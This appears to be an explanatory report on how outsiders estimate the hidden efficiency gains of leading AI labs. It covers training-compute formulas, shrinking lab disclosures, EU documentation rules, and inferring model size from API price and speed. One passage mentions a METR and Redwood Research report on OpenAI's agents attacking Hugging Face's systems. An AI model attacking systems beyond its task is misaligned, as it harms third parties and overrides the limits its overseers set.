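# Estimating the undisclosed efficiency gains of leading AI labs

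## What a hidden efficiency gain is

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make them more capable by spending more computation on training or by finding methods and data that yield more capability from the same computation. An efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods or data cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. A hidden gain is one that a company has but has not published. Since about 2020, leading labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have gradually stopped publishing how they build and train their strongest models, so outsiders have to estimate how efficient those labs have become.

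Governments want to know the size of hidden efficiency gains because much of their leverage over AI depends on computing hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that this leverage weakens if dangerous capabilities come to need less hardware. Rivals want to know because they can close a gap in chips by spending more, but that may not work if the gap comes from secret methods.

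### Training compute

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token. It converts the tokens to numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by large grids of other numbers, called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and adjusts the parameters after each batch so that the predictions fit the real text slightly better. In post-training, the shorter stages that follow, the developer rewards good answers and trains particular skills. People compare finished models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

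Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into all this, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). The usual approximation is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again, or 4N. That makes 6N per token.

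Kaplan and colleagues' formula leaves out the part of the compute that grows with the length of text the model handles at once (its context). That part is small when a layer's width is well above about a twelfth of the context length. Their contexts were 1,024 tokens long, so they could ignore it for any width well above 85. For a context of a million tokens, the width would have to be well above 83,000, so the formula undercounts compute for very long texts unless the model's design reduces the compute that long contexts need.

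A larger source of error is the mixture-of-experts design, in which many of the layers hold a large number of alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Such a model has both a total and an active parameter count, and the N in the formula has to be the active count.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek is a good example because it releases open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the larger model, V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion total parameters, 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens of pre-training. So C ≈ 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameters instead would give about 3.2 × 10^26, which is 33 times too high. The result covers pre-training only. Outsiders can check the parameter counts but have to trust DeepSeek on the number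 of tokens, a point that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made about an earlier DeepSeek model in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). For a closed model, which outsiders can use only through the developer's or a partner's service, they can check neither N nor D.

### Efficiency gain and effective compute

A curve can show how capability changes with training compute for one fixed set of methods. A better method moves the curve to the left, so reaching each level of capability takes less compute. The newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses this picture to define effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

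Suppose two labs each train a model with 10^26 FLOP. (Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than that.) Lab A uses published methods. Lab B has methods and data that let it reach any given score with a fifth of the compute that Lab A would need, an efficiency gain of 5×. Lab B's effective compute is then 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is how much Lab A would have to use to match Lab B's model.

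The 5× is measured against a baseline, here Lab A's methods. Suppose one of Lab B's tricks, worth 2×, had already been published but Lab A had not adopted it. Lab B would still be 5× ahead of Lab A, but only 2.5× would be hidden. A hidden gain also doesn't have to be a lead, since two labs can find the same trick independently and both keep it secret. Amodei allowed for this when he wrote that US labs might already have discovered some of the innovations that DeepSeek published.

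Labs call these gains "compute multipliers". Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds many of them: often small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and occasionally one of about 10×. He runs one of these companies and gave no data for these sizes. If they are roughly right and the gains multiply cleanly, two medium gains and one small one come to 4.8×, so a gap like the one between Lab A and Lab B could arise without any single breakthrough.

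Amodei measures the multiplier in dollars, so at 2×, a score that used to take a $10 million training run takes a $5 million one. He adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect on the curve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate hardware price performance, which converts dollars into operations, from algorithmic efficiency, which converts operations into performance. Effective compute starts from operations, so cheaper chips do not count as an efficiency gain, even if a lab halves its training bill by negotiating a discount.

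One can state a gain as less compute for the same capability or as more capability for the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does both, and one of its comparisons matches the example above. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. But the compute figures for closed models are outside estimates, and Epoch AI doubts in its newsletter that the comparison reflects progress in methods.

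The measured size of an efficiency gain can depend on the choice of baseline, even when all the details are public. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the training operations that successive image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network. By 2019, the best needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet had used. But AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30×.

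Another problem with a single multiplier is that some gains clearly vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared how small models of different designs improved with training compute. According to Epoch AI, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) had an advantage of 6.3× over the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16. Frontier training runs are around ten billion times larger than that, so estimating the gain at that scale from these experiments requires a very long extrapolation. If Lab B measured its 5× gain in small test runs, the gain in the full run could be well above or below 5×.

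### Training, running, algorithms and data

Running a finished model also takes compute, and a lab can reduce that amount without reducing the compute needed to train a model of the same capability. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the compute per token that its predecessor V3.2 needs, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. That makes V4-Pro about 3.7× more efficient to run, but it is weak evidence of how much training a model needs to reach a given score.

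The two types of gain are easy to confuse because outsiders see prices. A training gain often lowers the price too, since a smaller model that reaches the old score is cheaper to run. Amodei's example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost about a tenth as much to use. But a price can also fall because of a running gain, better chips or a thinner profit margin, so an analyst who credits every price cut to training will overstate the training gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) measures running efficiency mainly by the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, excluding hardware improvements. This estimate comes from work on the prices of open-weight models. Because it rests on few models and a short period, the paper pools it with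 three training-side estimates.

Gains also differ in where they come from. They are usually all called "algorithmic progress", but Epoch AI's newsletter argues that this is probably a misnomer, because most of the improvement may come from better data, including cleaner text, a better mix of sources, and synthetic text written by models for training. GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, do not differ enough in design to account for the estimated efficiency gains between them. The newsletter presents this argument with some doubt, since some studies that try to exclude models trained on synthetic data still find very fast progress. If the argument is right, hidden gains are harder to detect, because researchers can inspect a downloaded model's architecture but not the recipe for its training data.

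*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) lists secret data and secret algorithms as things a firm may keep from spreading. It also lists innovations that fit only the firm's own combination of models, hardware and surrounding software, which might be of little use to a rival who learned about them.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, should be treated separately. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT model with 3% of the training compute. This is a gain of more than 30× if BERT's own training compute is left out, but there is no saving if it is included. DistilBERT could not exist without BERT. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the idea of effective compute partly breaks down here, because distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability without making a higher level possible. So a surprisingly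 good small model from a closed lab may have been distilled from a large unreleased model rather than built with a secret method.

### One measurement, two unknowns

Anyone with access to a closed model can measure its capability by running benchmarks. Capability depends on the product of training compute and the efficiency gain, both of which are hidden from outsiders.

Suppose Lab B's model scores as well as published methods would with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An analyst who believes Lab B used 10^26 FLOP will estimate a hidden gain of 5×. One who believes it used 2.5 × 10^26 will estimate 2×, and one who believes it used 5 × 10^26 will estimate no hidden gain. All three estimates are consistent with the benchmark scores. Overestimating compute by some factor lowers the estimated gain by the same factor, and underestimating it raises the gain correspondingly. Errors in N and D also affect the compute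 estimate, so an analyst who puts both the active parameters and the tokens at twice their true values will estimate a quarter of the true gain.

A lab's compute should be estimated from N and D, because inferring it from the scores requires assuming that the lab is about as efficient as everyone else, and its efficiency is the quantity in question. A milder version of this assumption is common in the research literature. In the Epoch AI newsletter, the writer acknowledges that a paper of his own treated software quality as equal across all labs at any given time, an assumption he calls "clearly false".

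Even the visible quantity can only be estimated roughly. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to their training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds of the score (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers). At that rate, a fivefold efficiency gain would raise a model's score from 50% to about 63%. A three-point error near 50%, which a lab could easily cause by training towards the test, would shift the inferred effective compute by about 40%.

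An analyst starts estimating the two unknowns from the few facts that labs still disclose. The price and speed of a model's API (the interface through which outside software sends it text and gets answers) are clues to its active parameters, and analysts can also use the model's outputs to estimate its size. Leaks, official remarks and staff moves can provide evidence about almost anything, but their reliability varies widely. A hidden gain has to exceed the pace at which published methods improve, and comparing a lab's benchmark scores with its estimated compute gives some idea of how far above that pace it is.

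## Listing what labs stopped publishing and what they still disclose

Analysts don't have to estimate what a lab publishes about a model, so they start by listing what it has disclosed. The most important items are the parameter count, architecture, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI published most of these details for its best model in 2020, but almost none for GPT-4 in March 2023. By 2025, Google, Anthropic and xAI were also withholding most of them for their best models.

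### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The largest version has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. These published figures give a training compute of C ≈ 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula leaves out only a small part of the compute, because a twelfth of GPT-3's 2,048-token context is about 170, far below the width.

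The formula can be checked against the paper, because OpenAI trained eight sizes of model and charted their training compute. It put the 2.7-billion-parameter version at roughly 50 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The formula gives 56 petaflop/s-days, which is close to OpenAI's rounded figure.

OpenAI also listed five data sources and the weight of each in the training mix. Filtered web pages made up 60%, and Wikipedia 3%. The sources held about 499 billion tokens, but the model processed only 300 billion, because OpenAI used less than half of the web pages. It sampled the sources it thought best several times. An analyst who used the size of the dataset as D in the formula would overestimate GPT-3's compute by two-thirds. This mistake is still easy to make, because companies that disclose anything about quantity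 often disclose the size of the dataset.

GPT-3 was already a closed model, and its paper omitted some details. The paper described two of the training data sources, together 16% of the mix, only as collections of books from the internet. It named the chip, Nvidia's V100, and the owner of the cluster, Microsoft, but its account of the training process did not give the number of chips.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers exam results at length but discloses little about the model. It confirms that GPT-4 is a transformer, pre-trained on public and licensed data and then post-trained using human ratings of its answers. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the rest of the architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

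One graph in the report comes close to giving the compute away. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of the error in its next-token predictions, by fitting a curve to smaller models that it had trained with the same methods:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute, c is the error that would remain no matter how much compute a lab used, and a and b are constants fitted to the smaller models. Those models were trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was accurate. But the graph shows compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see the ratios between the runs but can't work out how much compute any of them used. A lab needs a curve like this to measure its own efficiency gains, and OpenAI had a version with the actual compute figures.

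*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), published the same month, criticized the omission of almost all the details and tried to infer them from that graph. It estimated that GPT-4 would have needed about 28 trillion training tokens if it followed the published scaling laws for ordinary models, but the largest reported dataset had 1.4 trillion. Assuming a mixture-of-experts design lowered the estimate to about 2 trillion tokens, with a base model of around 1.1 trillion parameters. The same graph therefore supported two values of D that differed by a factor of 14, depending on whether GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model, which OpenAI did not disclose.

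### How the other labs moved

The best record of what the other labs disclose is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and several other universities. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Of these, 34 concern the inputs to a model (data, compute, methods), 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition, the third, was still the latest in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which warned that the fall should be read carefully because the criteria had changed.

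Only 9 of the 100 questions in the 2025 index carried over unchanged. Another 55 were new, and several of the others became stricter. The number of companies that submitted their own reports fell from 14 to 7, and the researchers had to compile reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI. A company's effort affects its score, since the average rose by 9.7 points when companies responded to their draft scores in 2025. The index also included xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time, and all three are fairly secretive about at least part of what it measures.

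Still, some of the fall is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute (6.00 × 10^23 FLOP) and energy use in 2024 but neither in 2025. This was a reversal from the year before, when the index first asked companies to submit reports and several revealed their training compute for the first time.

Among the leading labs, Meta's score fell the most between 2024 and 2025. It lost 29 points, about half its score, while OpenAI lost 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but in 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second-to-last. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for the lowest score of 2025, with 14 points each.

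Total scores are a poor guide for estimating efficiency gains, though. Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI on almost everything in the index that either discloses, and it gets full marks for its acceptable-use policy, but both companies score zero on all nine questions about compute. Google and xAI each get one point out of nine, which, going by Wan and colleagues' counts, must be for naming the company that provides their computing.

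On the questions about the model itself, OpenAI, Google and xAI score zero out of four for o3, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3. Anthropic scores one for Claude 4. Judging by the published counts, it earned that point by disclosing which other models, if any, Claude 4 derives from. An analyst therefore cannot rule out that o3, Gemini 2.5 or Grok 3 was distilled from a larger model.

Meta is still the most useful of the five on these questions, despite its fall. Llama 4's parameter count and design are public because it is an open-weight model, and Meta also disclosed the size of its training data. Meta did not disclose how much compute the final training run used. Of the 13 companies, only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed this. Wan and colleagues add that companies disclose least about the models that Epoch AI estimates used the most compute.

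Labs also stopped disclosing how much their training data overlaps with benchmark questions. This affects the measured side of the estimate, because a model's score overstates its capability if it saw the questions in training. OpenAI measured the overlap for GPT-3 and again for GPT-4, where it reported statistics for each exam and admitted that parts of one benchmark had accidentally ended up in the training data. In 2025 none of the 13 companies disclosed the overlap for its main model. An analyst who infers a hidden gain from a lab's benchmark scores is therefore less able to tell whether those scores are inflated than someone who did the same with GPT-4.

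### Reasons for withholding, and the replies

OpenAI gave the same two reasons, competition and safety, for withholding every detail it left out about GPT-4, but the safety reason is weaker for some details than for others. Both reasons apply to training methods, because a published description gives the efficiency gain to any reader, whether a rival company or someone who should not have a model like GPT-4 at all. A parameter count or compute figure is much less useful for building a model. It mostly shows what scale to aim for and how efficient the lab has become, so a lab might well want to hide it from competitors, but the safety case for hiding it is weak.

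Wan and colleagues find it plausible that companies withhold compute details for competitive reasons, since those that invest heavily in compute may see it as what sets them apart. They point to copyright lawsuits as a reason to withhold data sources. Anthropic settled a lawsuit by authors for $1.5 billion, and a detailed list of sources could help future plaintiffs. Some companies gave other reasons for declining to take part in the index. One said it was too busy, and another thought such transparency inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses.

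The critics have a good example on security. Anthropic and Google have both cited security as a reason to withhold other items, yet both disclose enough about how they protect their models' parameters from theft to earn the point for that item. That topic would have the strongest security case for secrecy. The example doesn't settle much about training methods, however, because a company can describe its defences in general terms, while a general description of a training method would be of little use to researchers.

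The critics' main reply is that disclosure is a choice. IBM gets all 34 points for inputs, so neither the law nor the practical burden makes disclosure impossible. But IBM's position is very different from OpenAI's. IBM put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and few of its rivals would change their plans after reading how it spent the money. Its score is therefore weak evidence that a frontier lab could disclose the same information with little harm to its competitive position.

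Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's AI Index, points out that without training code, outside teams cannot reproduce results or examine how a lab trained its model, and buyers can judge a model only by its observed performance. The models that the AI Index tracked in 2025 were most commonly released through an API.

The other labs don't disclose their spending, which makes their training compute harder to estimate because the final pre-training run's share of a model's cost can vary widely. IBM spent about a fifth of its $10 million on that run, and the rest on data processing, experiments and post-training. Wan and colleagues put the final run's share at Writer at about 80%. If a newspaper learned that a closed lab spent $100 million on a model, the final run might have cost $20 million or $80 million, and an analyst's estimate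 of training compute would vary by the same factor of four.

### What is still public

Labs still publish their prices, and anyone with an account can measure how fast a model responds. But only IBM and Writer disclose how much compute and time their models need for a specified task on specified hardware, so an analyst estimating efficiency from a closed model's speed has to guess which chips it runs on.

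Labs also publish long documents about each release, often called model cards or system cards, which are most informative about testing and safety. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, and four, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published risk evaluations at release. All 13 publish terms of use and a change log. According to Wan and colleagues, the release documents generally leave out essential information about the model itself.

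Figures published for other purposes can sometimes be used to estimate training compute. Meta stated that training Llama 4 caused emissions equivalent to 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide, based on the electricity grids where the training took place. If those grids emitted 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, a value that Meta's statement does not give, training used about 5 million kilowatt-hours. AI21's 2024 figures imply 0.8 to 1.05 × 10^18 FLOP per kilowatt-hour, and at that rate Llama 4's training would have used roughly 4 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

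Each step of that estimate can go wrong. The answer would double if the grid emitted half as much carbon per unit of energy as assumed, or if the chips did twice as many operations per unit of energy as AI21's. Llama 4 comes in several sizes, so the analyst would have to find out which training runs the 1,999 tons cover. The estimate is still a useful check on a figure from 6 × N × D, because it does not depend on the parameter count or the number of tokens.

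Multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second in practice and by the training time in seconds gives another independent estimate of compute. For example, 10,000 chips each running at 3 × 10^14 operations per second perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days. DeepSeek disclosed the hardware and training time for its R1 model, and its later papers also give parameter and token counts. None of the five leading American labs in the index earned the points for hardware or training time.

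Open-weight developers are therefore the main public source on how people now build large models, and analysts use their models to guess what closed labs might be doing. The developers are less open about data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. So these models are little help in estimating efficiency gains from better data, which Epoch AI suspects are the larger part of the total.

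### What regulators and evaluators get to see

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the number of parameters and the compute used in training. Developers must give it to regulators on request, but the public has no right to see it. Regulators who request it could put the real values of N and C into the formula, while everyone else would still have to estimate them.

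The public part is a summary of the training data. Developers have had to publish this summary since August 2025, using the European Commission's template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, looked for these summaries in March 2026 and found none from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about data in other documents. The Commission could not enforce the requirement until later in 2026, which may explain the delay.

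Some smaller developers had published adequate summaries of their training data. Blankvoort and colleagues assessed five summaries, and four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss public model Apertus. Only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. The researchers conclude that if small teams can write a summary, well-funded labs can too. That is a fair reply to complaints about the workload, but it doesn't address the worry about lawsuits, which is more serious for a company with billions in revenue. The summaries are of limited use to an analyst anyway, since a list of sources reveals little about the filtering and mixing that make data better.

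Outside evaluators might also see what the public cannot. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. In September 2026, Amodei said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days that they should have editorial independence. Anthropic and OpenAI were both discussing "embedded" evaluation, in which an outside team works inside the lab.

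Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reports that in private negotiations, however, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies worried that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators' staff would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the embedded teams and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, one of the people said, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have shifted.

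Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may say whether it made major redactions. Reuters saw a contract of a kind that labs already use with some evaluators. Such a contract can bar them from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. The unnamed sources' version of the talks is hard to check, but the contract and the companies' replies show that labs have some control over what evaluators publish.

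In a report from earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but that their judgement calls in drafting and redacting it were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

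A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs said in the story that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property. Training compute and efficiency are plausible examples, so an evaluator might learn exactly how efficient a lab is and be unable to publish it. Readers who saw a notice of major redactions would know that something was missing, but they would still have to estimate the lab's efficiency.

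### The inventory

The table below lists the last disclosure for each item. OpenAI's entries cover only its flagship models, so they leave out any smaller models it has described in more detail. The other labs' entries come from the 2025 index, which covers models that were flagships in May 2025, so newer models may differ.

| Item | OpenAI | Google (Gemini 2.5), Anthropic (Claude 4), xAI (Grok 3) | Meta (Llama 4) | Best remaining clue |
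|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | GPT-3, 2020: 175 billion | Not disclosed | Disclosed, and anyone can count them | API price and speed; the model's outputs |
| Architecture | GPT-3, 2020: layers, width and other settings. GPT-4, 2023: only that it is a transformer | Not disclosed | Disclosed | Leaks; designs of open-weight models |
| Training compute | GPT-3, 2020: charted | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, but carbon emissions are | 6 × N × D, with estimates for N and D |
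| Training tokens | GPT-3, 2020: 300 billion | Not disclosed | Size of dataset | Counts for open-weight models, such as 33 trillion for DeepSeek's V4-Pro |
| Hardware | GPT-3, 2020: type of chip and owner of cluster | Google and xAI: compute provider only. Anthropic: nothing | Compute provider | Official remarks; leaks |
| Data sources | GPT-3, 2020: five sources and their weights | Points out of 12 on data acquisition: Google 4, Anthropic 3, xAI 0 | 4 points out of 12 | EU summaries, once labs publish them |
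| Training method | GPT-4, 2023: mentions human feedback, no details | No training code | No training code | Technical reports on open-weight models; staff moves |
| Overlap with benchmarks | GPT-4, 2023: statistics for each exam | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Scores on newly written tests |

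## Estimating model size from price and speed

A closed model's price and speed both depend on how much work the chips do for each token, which depends largely on the number of parameters. An analyst can therefore estimate a model's size from its price or speed, and use the active parameters as N in the formula for training compute.

### How a model is served

A trained model needs only a forward pass to process each token. The pass takes about two operations per active parameter, a third as many as training takes per token. For every pass, the chip has to read the parameters from its memory as well as do the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do up to 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers (one byte each) and read up to 3.3 × 10^12 bytes per second from memory. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a study for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) assumes that real systems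 sustain about 70% of that arithmetic speed and 75% of that memory bandwidth.

For a dense model, in which every token uses all the parameters, running on one chip, Erdil gives the time for one pass as

T = max(p × N / B, 2 × N × b / F)

where p is the number of bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, F the operations per second and b the batch, meaning the number of users the chip serves at once. The first term is the time to fetch the parameters and the second the time for the arithmetic. The chip can do both at the same time, so the slower one sets the pace.

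For a dense model with 33 billion one-byte parameters, an H100 running at peak speed needs 10 milliseconds to fetch the parameters from memory, but only about 0.03 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one user. One fetch can serve the whole batch, so the provider can add users at almost no cost until about 300 share it. Beyond that point the arithmetic takes longer than the fetch, and a bigger batch slows everyone down without making tokens cheaper. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that serving users one by one could cost a thousand times more per token than serving them in large batches.

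Input and output tokens put different loads on the chip. A model can read a whole prompt in one pass, so a single fetch of its weights covers thousands of tokens and arithmetic is the limit. It has to write its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it, and each new token requires another fetch. The chip also has to read back the KV cache, the intermediate results stored for the text so far. This cache grows with the length of the text, and each user has a separate one, so batching doesn't reduce the amount read per user. Memory bandwidth is therefore usually the limit on output. Labs tend to charge three to five times more for output than for input, and Pope and Patel took this gap as evidence that memory is a severe bottleneck.

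In a mixture-of-experts model, the chip does arithmetic with only the active parameters, but it has to fetch nearly all the parameters if the batch is large. If each token uses an eighth of the experts, chosen at random, the chance that none of 30 users needs a particular expert is (7/8)^30, or about 2%, so the chip fetches almost all of them. The price of input therefore depends mainly on the number of active parameters, while the price and speed of output also depend on the total. Mixture-of-experts models also need larger batches. The batch of 300 users in the dense example would grow in proportion to the ratio of total to active parameters, reaching almost 10,000 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

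### Size from the price of input

Because arithmetic is the limit on reading input, the cost of a million input tokens is roughly

cost = 2 × N × 10^6 / F × (price of the chip per second)

where N is the active parameter count. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 Coder has 480 billion total parameters and 35 billion active ones, so a million input tokens take 7 × 10^16 FLOP. An H100 running at half its 8-bit peak, or 10^15 operations per second, needs 70 seconds. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that costs $0.04.

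DeepInfra, a company that hosts open-weight models, charged $0.40. An analyst who mistook that price for the cost would infer about 360 billion active parameters, ten times the real number. The analyst would then overestimate training compute by the same factor and credit Alibaba with a tenth of its true efficiency gain.

Profit is probably only part of the gap, since DeepInfra is one of the cheaper hosts. Chips also sit idle when demand is low, and a real system rarely reaches the speed assumed in the formula. An analyst could assume that closed labs also charge about ten times the arithmetic cost and correct for that markup. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million input tokens at release (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*). On the same chip, that price would imply 4.5 trillion active parameters without the correction and 450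 billion with it. If Anthropic charged thirty times the arithmetic cost instead, the answer would be 150 billion, so the estimate depends more on the assumed markup than on anything the analyst can observe.

Many companies sell the same open-weight models at very different prices, which shows how loosely price follows cost. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, found that the highest price for a model was often at least ten times the lowest. For Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, prices ran from $0.20 to $2.90 per million tokens, with a median of about $0.70. Some of the difference reflects speed, reliability and existing corporate contracts, but MIRI's analyst found the size of the gap "deeply confusing".

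The lowest price for each model is more useful. In a competitive market it should be close to the cost of serving the model, and MIRI found that it rose steadily with size, by about $0.02 for every ten billion parameters on top of a fixed $0.03. This line gives a ceiling on a closed model's size. If the lab isn't losing money, its model is probably no larger than the largest dense model another company could profitably serve at the same price. The ceiling was about 2 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 2.8 trillion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though MIRI expected the real sizes to be smaller. If the cheapest hosts were selling at a loss to win customers, the real cost line would be steeper than MIRI's, and the ceiling would be too high. The ceiling would be too low if the lab served its model more cheaply than the hosts could, or itself sold at a loss.

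MIRI also compared mixture-of-experts models with this line, but only five of them. Three were priced like a dense model with a size between their own active and total parameter counts, perhaps nearer the total. The other two cost more than even their total parameter counts would suggest.

Closed models have no such competition. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models and the services that sell them, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at the same price from Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so analysts can't use a lower-priced host to estimate what it costs to run. The listed price, $3.85 per million tokens, is a blend of input and output prices. MIRI's blend, three input tokens to one output token, would give $10. A mix of 70% stored input at a tenth of the normal price, 20% new input and 10% output gives exactly $3.85. An analyst who compares blended prices from different years could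 therefore mistake a change in the blend for a price cut.

In *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (2026), Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti fitted the relationship between price and size directly, without calculating costs. They used about 276 models and fitted a separate curve for each year. Among the models with known sizes, the correlation between size and input price rose from 0.38 in 2024 to 0.80 in 2026. They then used the curves to estimate the sizes of closed models. For Claude Opus 4.6, priced at $5 per million input tokens, they estimated 46 trillion parameters, with a range of 14 to 150 trillion.

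That is hard to believe, because at one byte per parameter, 46 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 575 H100s before the chips stored any user's text. Premoli and colleagues' method also magnifies errors, because in their fits price rises much more slowly than size. Their published estimates imply that doubling the price multiplies the inferred size by about eight on the 2025 curve and by four on the 2026 curve. The 2025 curve puts GPT-5.2, at $1.75, at 74 trillion parameters, while the 2026 curve puts the more expensive GPT-5.4 at 11 trillion. The estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro, at $21, is about 145,000 trillion, which Premoli and colleagues call likely inaccurate because no other model was as expensive.

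Part of the magnification arises because Premoli and colleagues predicted price from size and then inverted the curve, which exaggerates extreme values when the data are noisy. Their 2026 curve explains 58% of the variation, so a curve that predicted size from price would have an exponent of about 1.2 rather than 2. Doubling the price would then slightly more than double the inferred size. The estimates would be less extreme, but they would still depend on closed labs setting prices the way sellers of open-weight models do.

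Long-context surcharges also offer clues to model size. Google charges 50% more for Gemini 3.1 when the context exceeds 200,000 tokens. Pope suggested to Patel that this may be roughly where reading the KV cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic. Assuming 100 billion active parameters, he calculated that the cache would hold about 1,700 bytes per token, which he found plausible, if a little small. By the same calculation, a cache of 3,400 bytes per token would imply 200 billion active parameters. The surcharge therefore suggests a ratio between cache size per token and active parameters, but not the value of either.

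### Size from speed

The fetch also limits how fast a single user can receive an answer. On one chip, the top speed is

tokens per second = B / (bytes read per token)

where the bytes include the parameters and the user's KV cache. The 33-billion-parameter model in the earlier example could therefore write at most 100 tokens per second on one H100, even for a customer willing to pay for the whole chip.

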